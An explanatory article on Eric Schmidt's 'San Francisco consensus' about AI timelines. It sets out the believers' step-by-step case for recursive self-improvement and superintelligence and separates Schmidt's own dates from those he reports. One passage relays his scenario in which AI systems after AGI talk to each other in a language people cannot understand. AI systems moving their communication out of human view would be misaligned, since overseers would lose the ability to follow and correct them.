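# Eric Schmidt's "San Francisco consensus" on imminent recursive self-improvement

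## Eric Schmidt and the phrase "San Francisco consensus"

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, uses the phrase "San Francisco consensus" for a belief he attributes to the people who build artificial intelligence in the San Francisco Bay Area. They expect AI systems to begin improving themselves soon and to match the best human experts within a few years, a stage the field calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They expect superintelligence shortly after that, by which Schmidt means a system more capable than all of humanity together. He has used the phrase since April 2025 in speeches, interviews and one essay. He mostly presents the belief as other people's, but he shares some of it and occasionally says "we" when describing it, so press reports have sometimes presented all of it as his own forecast.

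### Schmidt's career

Schmidt, born in 1955, started as a programmer. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalled moving to the Bay Area at 21 and working on the Unix operating system at Bell Labs and at Berkeley. He was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google and of its parent company Alphabet until 2017, and a technical adviser until 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Eric Schmidt*. He also helped close Google's purchase of the British AI laboratory DeepMind, for a sum he puts at $600 million. He therefore knows many of the people whose opinions he reports and talks about them as colleagues.

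His second career is in government advice. He chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for three years, according to *Eric Schmidt*, a biography published by his own philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences. In 2021 he launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which recommends ways for the United States to stay ahead in AI and other technologies, and he still chairs it. SCSP also runs the AI+ Expo, an exhibition in Washington. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, described drones buzzing over a crowd of technology executives, defence officials and recruits. In 2023 he joined the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, according to his website.

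He also invests in technology companies, including some in AI, and has run the aerospace manufacturer Relativity Space since 2025. In *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, Reda Sadki (2025) attributes the weight of Schmidt's words more to his current work advising heads of state than to his years at Google. In the version of his message to governments that he gave in Paris, Schmidt said that ChatGPT is already old news and that they are not prepared for what has come since.

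### The phrase from April 2025 to March 2026

The phrase can be traced to the AI+ Biotechnology Summit in Washington in April 2025. SCSP held the summit with the biotechnology commission to mark the release of the commission's final report, according to SCSP's *AI+ Biotechnology*. The notice for the podcast version, SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition* (2025), is dated 16 April and places the summit in the previous week. About 600 people attended, according to RealClearBooks' *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026).

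In the transcript extract *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, Schmidt (2025) starts with "We believe, as an industry" and predicts AI programmers and AI mathematicians within a year and AGI in three to five years. He then adds, with a "by the way", that he calls this the San Francisco consensus because everyone who believes it is in San Francisco. "It may be in the water," he says. Because he names the consensus only after giving the forecasts, a listener could easily take them for his own, and some did. Al-Sibai, in *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control*, wrote that Schmidt himself "predicted" AGI in three to five years and attributed only the later date for superintelligence to the consensus, although the name covers both in the transcript.

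He distinguished the consensus from his own view more clearly three months later, in a speech at the RAISE Summit, a technology conference in Paris, which Sadki dates to 9 July. He said that a group of people he works with, all in San Francisco, "have all basically convinced themselves" that the entire world will change within a few years. He calls this a consensus because the members agree, but "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true". The RAISE Summit page *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch* gives separate estimates of about three years for the builders and about six for Schmidt. Sadki's summary, "within three to six years", seems to combine them.

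Schmidt repeated the joke in the autumn, in a conversation in Saudi Arabia with Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist and founder of World Labs. "Maybe it's the weather or the drugs or something," he said of the San Franciscans in the recording, which Moonshots Podcast (2025) released in November. He added that he expected superintelligence to arrive later than they did.

On 1 December, Schmidt spoke at a Harvard Kennedy School forum. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), a report in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, presents the consensus as "his theory" and gives four years as his own timeline for AI that learns by itself. His quoted words are more guarded: "the belief is that this is coming."

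Ten days later his essay, also called *The San Francisco Consensus*, appeared in the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford series on AI and society. In March 2026 he used the phrase again at the Abundance Summit, a conference hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The forecasts he attached to it changed between occasions.

| Date | Occasion | What the believers expect |
|---|---|---|
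| April 2025 | AI+ Biotechnology Summit, Washington | AGI within three to five years; superintelligence within six |
| July 2025 | RAISE Summit, Paris | "The entire world will change" in two to six years, three on average |
| November 2025 | Moonshots Podcast, Saudi Arabia | Superintelligence within three to four years |
| December 2025 | Harvard forum | AI that learns by itself; The Harvard Crimson gives four years, as Schmidt's own date |
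| December 2025 | Essay, *The San Francisco Consensus* | Superintelligence within two to five years |
| March 2026 | Abundance Summit | Superintelligence within two to three years |

These forecasts cover more than one event, and a changed world, a system that learns by itself and a superintelligence could arrive years apart. Schmidt's outer limit for superintelligence moved from 2031 in the Washington talk to 2029 in the Abundance Summit talk. That may reflect a real change of mood among AI developers, but it may equally be that Schmidt was speaking loosely without notes, since he cites no survey for any of the figures. He relies instead on the views of people he knows. In March 2026 he said that everyone in San Francisco believes this, then corrected himself to "everyone I know, anyway".

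### The essay

Schmidt explains the serious side of the joke about the water in his essay for *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection of 21 essays on the economics of transformative AI that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published on 11 December. Project Liberty Institute's press release, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* (2025), lists Schmidt's among four short "vision essays" on where the technology may go. The others are by a finance chief at OpenAI, a computer scientist and a venture capitalist.

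In *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt defines a consensus as a set of beliefs that most experts share, in this case technologists, scientists and entrepreneurs. He compares the San Francisco consensus with two earlier ones. The Keynesian consensus was the agreement after the Second World War that governments should steer the economy by managing demand, and the Washington consensus was the later programme of free trade, privatisation and tight budgets that international lenders urged on poorer countries. Such periods of agreement, he writes, have always combined observable truths with underlying ideological commitments. The comparison is unflattering, since economists and voters eventually turned against much of both programmes. Schmidt himself cautions that a widespread belief is not necessarily true. He adds that Silicon Valley has particular reason for humility, because many of its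 people, including him, were far too optimistic in the 2000s about what the internet would do to society.

The name also ties the view to one region. Schmidt writes that it is widespread but not universal even in Silicon Valley, and that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace of progress and its social effects. He adds that China has focused less on AGI and more on putting AI to practical use.

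The essay is the only place where he sets out the content of the belief as a list. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who writes a blog on technology and innovation, quotes the passage. Doomers and accelerationists quarrel in public over whether AI threatens human survival, Schmidt says there, and the experts are also split over regulation and over whether companies should publish their models. Yet "most of those leading the development of AI" agree on three premises:

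1. Ever-larger models can go on driving rapid progress in AI, as the so-called scaling laws suggest.
2. The revolution will come much sooner than people used to expect, with many experts now looking for superintelligence in two to five years.
3. Transformative AI will bring humanity benefits without precedent.

Because the list includes a claim about benefits, someone who accepts its claims about scaling and timing but expects superintelligence to end badly would fall outside the consensus as the essay defines it. The Washington talk left more room for such people. According to the account in RealClearBooks, Schmidt described the prospect there as one of great benefits and also of possible human extinction, and compared the way through to the eye of a needle.

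The list doesn't include self-improvement, although it is central to the account Schmidt gives in his talks. It appears a little later in the essay, as part of what follows if the consensus proves right. In that case, many experts expect AI systems to improve their own abilities without human help and set off an intelligence explosion, in which each gain in capability leads to further gains.

### The vocabulary

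Schmidt explains most of these words, though not always in the same way. Some disagreements about the consensus arise because speakers mean different things by the same words.

Scaling laws are patterns researchers have observed in which models improve predictably as developers increase computing power (or "compute"), training data and model size. Schmidt's version at Harvard was broader. With more data, electricity and chips, he said, "you get this emergent behavior, one after the other". By emergent behaviour he means new abilities that nobody programmed in, such as reasoning. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts its data, and they can't be used to forecast which new ability will appear or when.

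An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using software tools. Sadki reports that Schmidt described agents in Paris as "Language in, memory in, language out." Schmidt gave the example of a man who wants to build a house in California. One agent finds the plot, another works out the building rules, another designs the house and picks the contractor, and a last one sues the contractor when the house turns out badly. He chose an ordinary example because he thinks nearly every business and government office relies on similar sequences of tasks.

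In Washington, Schmidt defined AGI as a system "as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker, politician". In Saudi Arabia, he used the looser and more common phrase, a human level of intelligence. A forecast of three to five years is much bolder under the Washington definition.

On the Moonshots Podcast, Schmidt defined superintelligence (or ASI, for artificial superintelligence) as intelligence equal to "the sum of everyone", or better. Li, sitting beside him, thought she was agreeing when she gave the everyday meaning as "better than any human", but that is a much lower standard. As she went on to point out, software already beats any single person at translating between dozens of languages, and nobody would conclude from this that it is more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In Paris, Schmidt suggested testing for superintelligence by whether a system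 could prove something people know to be true with a proof that humans could not understand, even collectively.

Transformative AI (TAI) is an older term that the editors of the Stanford volume adopted. They define it by its effect, economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in much less time. Wladawsky-Berger takes this to mean that a system could be transformative without matching people at every kind of thinking. Schmidt calls AGI the more ambitious cousin of TAI.

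The hardest term to pin down is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds the next. In the Washington talk, Schmidt cited claims from OpenAI and Anthropic that computers were writing 10 to 20 percent of the code in their research programmes, and told the audience, "That's called recursive self improvement." At Harvard he used a much stricter definition. "Recursive self improvement is when it's learning on its own," The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying. He added that this was not yet true, because someone who sets up a huge data centre still has to tell the system to learn. He kept to the stricter meaning at the Abundance Summit. RSI had therefore already begun by the definition he gave in April 2025, but had still not begun in March 2026 by the one he has used since.

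## The case for the consensus, step by step

Schmidt has presented the believers' argument in pieces over several talks. Put in order, the pieces form six steps, most of which depend on the one before. The table labels each step by how much anyone can know about it. "Observation" means people have already seen it happen, "extrapolation" means an existing trend has to continue, and "assumption" means the step has no precedent.

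| Step | Claim | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger models with more compute keep getting better | Observation so far, extrapolation from here |
| 2 | Language, memory, agents and reasoning combine into systems that finish long tasks | Observation for some tasks, extrapolation for the rest |
| 3 | Programming and mathematics go first | Mostly observation |
| 4 | AI systems do AI research | Observation for writing code, extrapolation for the rest |
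| 5 | Research speeds up beyond human pace | Extrapolation, resting on an assumption about compounding |
| 6 | AGI arrives, then superintelligence | Assumption |

### Scaling has not yet hit a limit

Scaling laws let developers estimate in advance how much a larger model will improve, which makes spending heavily on the next one less risky. It is unclear how long this pattern will last. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the Abundance Summit, Schmidt said that he and a team had worked on this for years and that "the ultimate scaling laws are not done yet". He keeps asking his friends when the curve will flatten, and so far they have seen no sign of it. He expects a limit ("There will be one, right?") but said the industry is running towards it and has not found it yet.

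The case for continued progress also rests on more than one scaling law. In an interview that Moonshots (2025) released in July, Schmidt credited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, with the argument that there are three. The first covers the initial training of a large model. The second covers what Schmidt calls test-time training, in which a model goes on updating itself while people use it. The third covers reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on which attempts worked. Schmidt said that the first law still held and that, in Amodei's view, the other two had only begun to produce gains. If Amodei is right, a laboratory that got less and less from larger training runs could still make progress in the other two ways.

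The past gains are documented, but Schmidt is extrapolating the future ones, and his evidence is that nobody he knows has seen the curve flatten. He also calls electricity the "natural limit" on how fast AI can accelerate. Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail*, presented this limit as a weakness of the United States.

### Systems that finish long tasks

In Paris, Schmidt described three changes that together let a model that predicts text do a job as well as answer questions. Sadki calls them the revolutions of language, agents and reasoning. Language lets people instruct a system in ordinary words, and lets one system pass work to another. Memory lets a system keep track of what it has already done, and software tools let it act on the result. In the July interview, Schmidt gave the example of a company that writes down the task it wants done and connects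 its databases through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to other software. The model then writes the program that does the task. Schmidt thinks many software firms whose products used to make such connections are now in trouble.

Long tasks need reasoning because errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. It does much better if it can notice a mistake, go back and try another way. Schmidt urged the Paris audience to watch o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, go "forward and backward" through a problem. He estimates that this kind of work takes thousands of times more electricity than a simple query, which is one reason the believers want so many data centres.

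The tasks in Schmidt's examples grew longer within a year. In the July interview he marvelled at a research tool that had spent about twelve minutes writing him a paper on factory automation. By March 2026 he was talking about a system that worked through the night. Dave Blundin, an investor who shared the stage with him, said that in January his coding tools had still worked like an auto-complete that he had to supervise. Now he had started six jobs backstage and expected them to be finished when he came off. These anecdotes describe real use, but they involve different tasks and come from people with money in the industry.

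The step from there to human-level intelligence is a prediction. Schmidt said in July that "many people believe" planning combined with very deep memory would be enough. He said there was evidence of planning but offered none for the rest of the claim.

### Why programming and mathematics go first

Schmidt expects AI to master programming and mathematics before anything else, and he has given much the same reasons since mid-2025. The first is that programming languages and mathematical notation have far fewer components than English and follow exact rules, so a model has less to learn and there is less room for misinterpretation.

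He also calls both fields "scale-free", meaning that a system can practise in them for as long as it has electricity. It needs no sensors or physical measurements, and for programming it can start from a vast stock of public code. Mathematicians, he said in Paris, "just make stuff up all day" at a whiteboard, and a computer can do the same without getting tired. Other sciences are slower to practise. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physics, Schmidt says, is short of data, though researchers can generate some artificially. He expects biology to follow soon after programming and mathematics, and robots to come later because hardware takes longer.

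Endless practice helps only if something checks the work, and in both programming and mathematics a computer can do the checking. A programmer can run a new program against a test, and proof-checking software can confirm that each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. During training, the model makes many attempts, the checker identifies the ones that work, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more like them.

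Schmidt saw an early case at Google in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at Go, a board game whose rules determine who has won. In the interview transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he recalls that in roughly the second game the program played a move no one had seen in 2,500 years of play. The team then turned to predicting how proteins fold, which he calls "the perfect problem" because it had a defined endpoint. He concludes that these systems lack common sense and so need what he calls a validation function, a way of testing whether an answer is good.

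Schmidt's favourite illustration comes from a start-up he is involved with. A young programmer there, who works on user interfaces, told him that he writes a specification of what he wants and a test of whether the result is right. He starts the system at seven in the evening, it finishes at about four in the morning, and he looks at what it has made after breakfast. Schmidt reckons that the same work would once have taken him ten programmers and six months at Google. The programmer still does the two parts that need judgment, deciding what to build and deciding what would count as success. Schmidt himself says the method works "if you can define the evaluation function".

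The people who make AI also had a social reason to automate programming first. They are programmers, and programmers, Schmidt said, build the tools they need themselves, as he and his colleagues did when they wrote an early email system at Berkeley. Being programmers may also partly explain why they believe in the consensus so strongly, since in Schmidt's account they are watching their own skill lose its value. He includes himself: "My God, I'm over."

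This step has the best support of the six, since anyone can watch the systems write code. It matters to the rest of the argument because Schmidt calls mathematics and programming the basis of "kind of everything". AI research in particular consists largely of writing programs and checking whether a score went up.

### A thousand researchers and a million agents

Schmidt covers the next two steps in a thought experiment. He told it most fully at the Abundance Summit, where he presented it as San Francisco's reasoning. He asks his audience to imagine a technology company with a thousand excellent AI researchers. The company switches on an AI research agent and can then run as many copies of it as its electricity allows, perhaps a million. The copies need no food, pay, housing or personnel department.

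The agents set to work on the company's models. They can tell whether they are succeeding because AI research has what Schmidt calls "clear metrics", such as scores on a test of reasoning. The models were already improving, and hiring more people would speed that up. Schmidt says a million agents would speed it up so much that "this is essentially a superintelligence moment".

A million agents would outnumber the company's human researchers a thousand to one. Even if each agent did only a hundredth of a researcher's work, together they would do the work of ten thousand researchers, and the company would have eleven times its previous research effort. But research would go eleven times faster only if the work divided neatly among the agents. It often doesn't, because one experiment may have to wait for the result of another, and the experiments need chips that the agents are already using.

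An explosion requires gains that compound, however many researchers the company adds. If it ran the same million agents month after month, its models would improve quickly, but by roughly the same amount each month. The believers need each improved model to replace the old agents, so that next month's researchers are better and make a larger improvement. Progress then grows in proportion to what the agents have already achieved, which is exponential growth. If better agents also find ways to run more copies on the same electricity, growth is faster still. Schmidt introduces the example with this idea, saying the believers expect a system that can improve itself to learn faster than people can, "because we're biologically limited", but the example itself shows only the first jump.

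Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, illustrates compounding in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) by comparing an AI system that could develop its own successor to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head "without any outside technology needed". He thinks such a system could exist within two years. It would still depend on outside factories for chips and outside power stations for electricity, so it would be less self-sufficient than the printer in his comparison.

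According to the leading laboratories, computers were already writing some of their research code when Schmidt spoke in Washington, and the systems have become much better at coding since. But researchers also have to choose a question and lay out the steps towards an answer. In the July interview, one of the hosts said that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had told him during a visit that a model couldn't be expected to discover relativity from scratch. If people first set up a framework, though, the model would follow it very well, like a vine on a trellis. Brown thought that models would soon build the framework themselves, and the host understood OpenAI to expect this within 2025.

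Schmidt was more cautious in the same interview, saying that no system could yet generate "its own objective and its own question". In March 2026 he had just spent a week reviewing work on recursive self-improvement and found that the scientists didn't agree on how to do it. He said their laboratory tests worked, but only in limited cases that amounted to demonstrations. So the thought experiment's agents, which do research without being told what to look for, are still an extrapolation from agents that write code on request.

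### AGI, then superintelligence

In the July interview Schmidt used the same million agents to reach a more modest conclusion. He argued that adding a million AI scientists to the human ones should make improvement fast enough to produce a specialised "savant" in every field. A full set of savants would come close to AGI as he defined it in Washington. He was confident about the savants but left open whether they would ever "unify" into a superintelligence.

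He said the greatest scientists were experts in one field who saw a pattern there and applied it to an unrelated problem, but today's models couldn't do this. Their training rewards them for fairly simple goals, such as beating a human or answering a question correctly, and does little to prepare them for changes in the rules. He called this the non-stationarity problem and said the answer wouldn't be known for years.

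Believers answer this doubt in several ways. The simplest, which Schmidt reported in Washington, is that superintelligence arrives "just based on scaling". He had described another in an earlier talk at Harvard, quoted in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement*. In that version, computers start talking to each other some years after AGI, probably in a language people can't understand, and their collective intelligence rises very rapidly. He said he was parroting "Sam's speech at OpenAI", presumably Sam Altman's. In the scenario *AI 2027*, about a fictional company called OpenBrain, a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher and then superintelligence appear within months of each other in 2027. That sequence doesn't need a savant in every field first, because the AI only has to become good at AI research, and its research produces the rest.

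This last route is the strongest because it offers an answer to the objection that today's methods lack some essential idea. In the Moonshots (2025) transcript of the November 2025 conversation with Li, which omits speakers' names, someone who seems to be Schmidt says that real superintelligence will "probably need another algorithmic breakthrough". A believer can reply that a million tireless AI researchers are the best means anyone has had of finding one. That reply works only if the agents can discover the idea they lack, and they may not be able to if that idea is the ability to see across fields. Nobody has seen a machine make such a discovery, so this step remains an assumption.

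The test for superintelligence that Schmidt proposed in Paris is a true theorem with a proof that no human can understand. People could trust such a theorem without knowing why it holds, because proof-checking software can confirm every line of an argument that no reader can follow.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through nearly two thousand configurations that no person could have checked by hand. Other mathematicians still understood the strategy of the proof, so it wouldn't pass Schmidt's test, which requires the ideas themselves to be beyond everyone. That is hard to establish, because a proof that baffles every mathematician this year may be clear to some of them in ten years. The test also covers only mathematics, one of the two fields that Schmidt expects machines to master first. A system could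 pass it and be no better than a good student at biology or politics, and it would then fall well short of superintelligence as he defines it.

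## What Schmidt himself believes about the timing

Listeners often take Schmidt for a believer in the San Francisco consensus because he explains it so fluently, and he does agree with most of it. He thinks AI will keep improving, that superintelligence is coming and that governments aren't ready for it. He disagrees with the believers mainly about timing. On the two occasions when he compared his own timeline with theirs, in Paris in July 2025 and in Saudi Arabia that autumn, his was longer.

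He seldom makes the comparison, though. More often he gives only the San Francisco figure, and the audience has to infer from a phrase such as "the belief is" whether he agrees. The last column of the table records whether he reported each forecast as other people's, endorsed it as his own or added a reason to doubt it. The calendar dates are calculated from the month in which he spoke or published.

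| Date and occasion | Event | Years | Implied date | Schmidt's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Washington | AGI | 3 to 5 | 2028 to 2030 | Reports, in words that sound like his own |
| April 2025, Washington | Superintelligence | Within 6 | By 2031 | Reports |
| July 2025, Paris | The whole world changes | About 3 | 2028 | Reports |
| July 2025, Paris | The whole world changes | About 6 | 2031 | Endorses |
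| July 2025, Moonshots interview | Superintelligence | Within 10 | By 2035 | Endorses |
| November 2025, Saudi Arabia (release date) | Superintelligence | 3 to 4 | 2028 to 2029 | Reports, and expects it later |
| 1 December 2025, Harvard | RSI | 4 | 2029 | Unclear; says it is "not true today" |
| 11 December 2025, essay | Superintelligence | 2 to 5 | 2027 to 2030 | Reports, with reservations |
| March 2026, Abundance Summit | Superintelligence, by way of RSI | 2 to 3 | 2028 to 2029 | Reports, and doubts that the science exists yet |
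| October 2026, Blackstone interview | Superintelligence | Within 2 | By 2028 | Reports, according to a second-hand account |
| October 2026, Norges Bank interview | AGI | 5 to 10 | 2031 to 2036 | Reports, according to a second-hand account |

In April 2025, Schmidt reported that believers in the consensus expected superintelligence within six years. By October 2026, he reported that they expected it within two, which made their latest date about three years earlier. Schmidt's own forecasts are too few to show a trend. Only two rows give a date that is clearly his, and both are from July 2025.

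### His own dates

The Paris speech allows the clearest comparison because Schmidt gave both estimates himself, on the same day and for the same event. According to Sadki, he said the builders' estimates averaged three years and his own, more conservative estimate was six. The RAISE Summit summary of the speech gives the same numbers. The event is vague, since people could argue for years over whether the entire world had changed, so the dates matter less than the ratio between the two estimates. Schmidt expected the change to take about twice as long as the builders did.

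The interview that Moonshots released about a week later gives a later date for a better-defined event. The Singju Post's *Ex-Google CEO* (2025) dates the interview to 17 July. In the opening clip, someone asks, "When do you see what you define as digital super intelligence?" and the answer is "within 10 years". The transcript doesn't label the speakers in the clip, but the answer is presumably Schmidt's, since he was the guest. Ten years from then is 2035, four years after the latest date he had reported in Washington that spring.

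Schmidt's two July answers are compatible, since he could expect the upheaval around 2031 and superintelligence some time before 2035. Agents that took over most office work could change the world without any of them being superintelligent, and he spent much of the Paris speech on such agents.

He attached no probability to either figure, which makes the ten years hard to compare with San Francisco's three or four. Someone who sees an even chance of superintelligence by 2030 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2035 could truthfully answer "about five years" or "within ten years". Schmidt and the believers may therefore differ partly because they gave a best guess and he gave a safe outer limit. That can't be the whole explanation, because he said in Saudi Arabia that he expected superintelligence later than they did. He gave no number of his own there, and said the industry believes it will get to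 superintelligence but doesn't know exactly how long that will take.

### How reports of a belief became his predictions

The Harvard Crimson's article on the December 2025 Harvard forum is the best example of journalists turning Schmidt's reports of the consensus into his own forecasts, because it quotes him enough to check the reporter's summary. The article opens by saying that Schmidt "predicted" that AI would be able to learn from itself within four years. The next paragraph treats the San Francisco consensus as his theory and adds that on the day of the forum "he set the timeline at four years". None of the article's quotations from him mention four years. It quotes him as saying that self-directed learning doesn't happen today and that "the belief is that this is coming", but he doesn't say whose belief it is.

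The reporter was wrong to attribute the theory to Schmidt, who had been crediting it to people in San Francisco since April and had warned in Paris that it might be false. But the reporter may have been right that the four-year estimate was Schmidt's own. The believers argue that self-improvement will come first and lead to superintelligence. Only weeks earlier, Schmidt had reported that they expected superintelligence in three to four years, by late 2029 at the latest. If they had also expected self-improvement to take four years, it would have arrived no earlier than the superintelligence it was supposed to produce. The estimate makes more sense coming from someone who expects everything to happen later than they do.

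If the four-year estimate is Schmidt's own, his three estimates from 2025 form a sensible sequence, with self-improvement around the end of 2029, a changed world around 2031 and superintelligence by 2035. This is slower than the San Francisco consensus. The last stages could take years, while in *AI 2027* they follow one another within months. But Schmidt gave the estimates on three occasions and never combined them, so the sequence is a reconstruction.

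Schmidt's way of talking makes such mistakes easy. At Harvard he gave his own judgment that computers able to make medical conjectures and discover new facts looked "very close". In the next sentence he reported that "many people believe" there will be AI mathematicians within a year. Journalists writing short articles tend to attribute both views to him. Al-Sibai did something similar with the AGI date from the Washington talk.

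An account can also attribute the forecast correctly but misstate what it predicts. RealClearBooks correctly described the Washington prediction as a view that Schmidt "laid out", but defined the AGI in it as a system that extends its own capabilities without human input. In the talk, Schmidt defined AGI as a system that matches the smartest mathematician or artist. A system could be that capable and still need people to tell it what to work on. Combining the two definitions turns a date for AGI into a date for self-improvement as well, which is the part of the argument that Schmidt doubts most.

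### The reservations in the essay

The essay that Schmidt published ten days after the Harvard forum is the most useful guide to his doubts, because he could choose his words more carefully than on stage. In the English text that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, he attributes the estimate of two to five years to "many" AI experts. He describes them as expecting "hockey-stick graphs", curves that stay flat and then rise sharply, for scientific progress, financial returns and human progress. He then lists reasons to be cautious about these predictions.

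His most general reason for doubt is that experts can agree and be wrong. He sees the Keynesian and Washington consensuses as mixtures of observation and ideology. If the San Francisco consensus is the same kind of mixture, the observation would be that models have improved over the past several years, and the ideology would be the confidence that they will keep improving until they reach superintelligence and that the result will be good. Schmidt doesn't divide the premises this way himself, but his comparison suggests it.

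His second reason is Silicon Valley's earlier optimism about the internet, which he shared while running Google. He writes that disinformation, a mental health crisis and the use of the network as a weapon then spoiled that vision.

The parallel with the internet is a weaker argument against the believers' dates than it may look. The internet did spread quickly, and its enthusiasts were right that it would reach nearly everyone, but they were wrong about the consequences. The parallel therefore counts mostly against the third premise of the consensus, that transformative AI will bring unprecedented benefits. A believer could accept the parallel and still expect superintelligence in 2028, but worry more about its effects.

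The essay contains two other doubts that bear more directly on whether the forecast will come true. Schmidt writes that some leading thinkers don't see today's large language models as a plausible route to transformative AI, let alone AGI. If they are right, the premise about scaling fails, and so do the short timelines, which assume that developers already have the right kind of system and only need to make it bigger.

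Schmidt takes the other doubt from Peter Thiel, the investor who complained that the internet had left the physical world much as it was. Thiel famously said that people had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, the old length limit of a Twitter post. Schmidt asks whether the AI revolution will bring the flying cars or only recipes in the style of Emily Dickinson. Models could keep improving with little effect on the economy, in which case the believers could be right about the tests their systems pass without being right that the world will change.

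Schmidt doesn't take a position on these questions in the passage. He writes that *if* the San Francisco consensus is true and AI proves transformative, the next few years will be decisive. He discusses self-improvement and the intelligence explosion only after stating this condition, and leaving it out would make his forecast seem far more confident than it is.

### What he accepts

Schmidt does not say "if" when he talks about what is already happening. At Harvard he said of systems that combine language, agents and reasoning, "It's happening very quickly." In the opening clip of the Moonshots interview, a speaker who must be Schmidt says that nobody knows what superintelligence will deliver "but we know it's coming". At the Abundance Summit in March 2026 he said that no government and no single company could stop or control the development, according to the transcript in The Singju Post.

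He also accepts the believers' view of how large the change will be. In March he put the world "10 or 15%" of the way into the effects of AI. He called the present boom the biggest he had seen, after living through three or four, and said he saw no sign of the collapse that sceptics keep expecting within six to nine months. He thought the reasoning systems that already exist would have moved humanity forward even if progress stopped at once. That gives him a reason to urge governments to act even if San Francisco is wrong about when superintelligence will arrive.

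He is investing on the same judgment, and has started a data centre company with friends. At the summit he said the United States would be short of an estimated 92 gigawatts of power between then and 2030, which he compared to about sixty nuclear plants. He reckoned each gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion to build and equip, so a hundred would cost $5 trillion, and he said the country could raise that much in five years.

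These are bets that demand for AI will keep growing. They would pay off if superintelligence came in 2028, or if it came in 2035 and businesses bought ordinary agents in the meantime.

He was just as confident in October 2026 on *In Good Company*, the podcast of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Hindustan Times' *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI could leave companies needing* reports that he rejected the idea of a bubble and pointed to the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue. He has a financial interest in that growth, as Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, put his stake in Anthropic at roughly 1 percent, which could be worth $20 billion if the company goes public at its target valuation of $2 trillion.

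An investor in that position has good reason to say the boom is real, so his remarks about its size deserve some skepticism. His doubts about the date deserve more trust, because a forecast of superintelligence by 2028 would help the value of his shares, and he keeps declining to make it in his own name.

Schmidt doesn't doubt that AI companies move fast. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same podcast, describes a cycle in which a company spends about six months creating a leading model and two more testing it, and the model becomes obsolete five months after release. He can still expect a long wait for superintelligence, because rapid improvement doesn't guarantee that any new model will have the missing abilities.

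### What he thinks is missing

At the Abundance Summit, Diamandis asked Schmidt how fast he imagined AI would accelerate. Schmidt described the view held in San Francisco, explicitly attributing it with phrases such as "in this thinking", "in this argument" and "the way this is expressed in San Francisco". He ended with "The belief in San Francisco is this occurs within two to three years." He gave no figure of his own.

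He had already explained his hesitation a few minutes earlier. Recursive self-improvement was "really interesting and terrifying also", he said, but it wasn't happening yet. He said it was "easy to convince yourself" that fully human-like computer agents would exist within a year or two, but "we don't have the science for that yet". In Paris he had said that the San Franciscans had convinced themselves. In both places he seems to be warning that people who watch a system improve every month stop noticing the parts of the problem that nobody has solved.

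Schmidt sees building a system that sets its own direction as the unsolved part. He said he would like to type, in effect, "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned", but that this "doesn't work yet". He has used this strict sense of self-improvement since the Harvard forum. A laboratory where AI writes most of the code would not meet it, so someone using a looser sense could say self-improvement has already begun without disputing any fact.

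Several forecasts he gave as his own in the same session fit a slower timetable better than San Francisco's. He expects the very best programmers to become more valuable, because people still have to control these systems "at the moment". He urged universities to stop everything else and design a course, starting in September, to teach first-year students how to instruct AI models. Students who took it in 2026 would normally graduate in 2030, after the believers' date for superintelligence.

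He was most definite about physical work. At Relativity Space, his rocket company, skilled assemblers fit tubes together to fine tolerances and notice when something is wrong. He thought robots would learn to do this eventually, "but not for a long time".

None of this is strong evidence. People give sensible advice for the world they know even when they suspect it will soon vanish, and robots could lag behind software for years after a machine became smarter than everyone. Still, if Schmidt expected an intelligence greater than all of humanity's within three years, he might be less sure that rocket assembly would resist automation. He sounded more like someone planning for a decade in which people direct very capable machines.

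### Whether his view moved in 2026

By March he had moved a little towards the believers. In the conversation with Fei-Fei Li, the speaker who seems to be Schmidt had said that real superintelligence would "probably need another algorithmic breakthrough". At the Abundance Summit, Blundin asked him almost the same question, whether AI needed one more big advance in basic science or whether scaling up existing methods would lead to self-improvement and then to AGI. Schmidt said it was "too early to know the answer". He added that there was evidence self-improvement would work, though only from limited laboratory tests.

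He had good reason to become less sure. He told the summit that the change in programming had "all happened in the last three months", so most of it came after the conversation in Saudi Arabia. He also mentioned an AI that had written a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions a machine can run.

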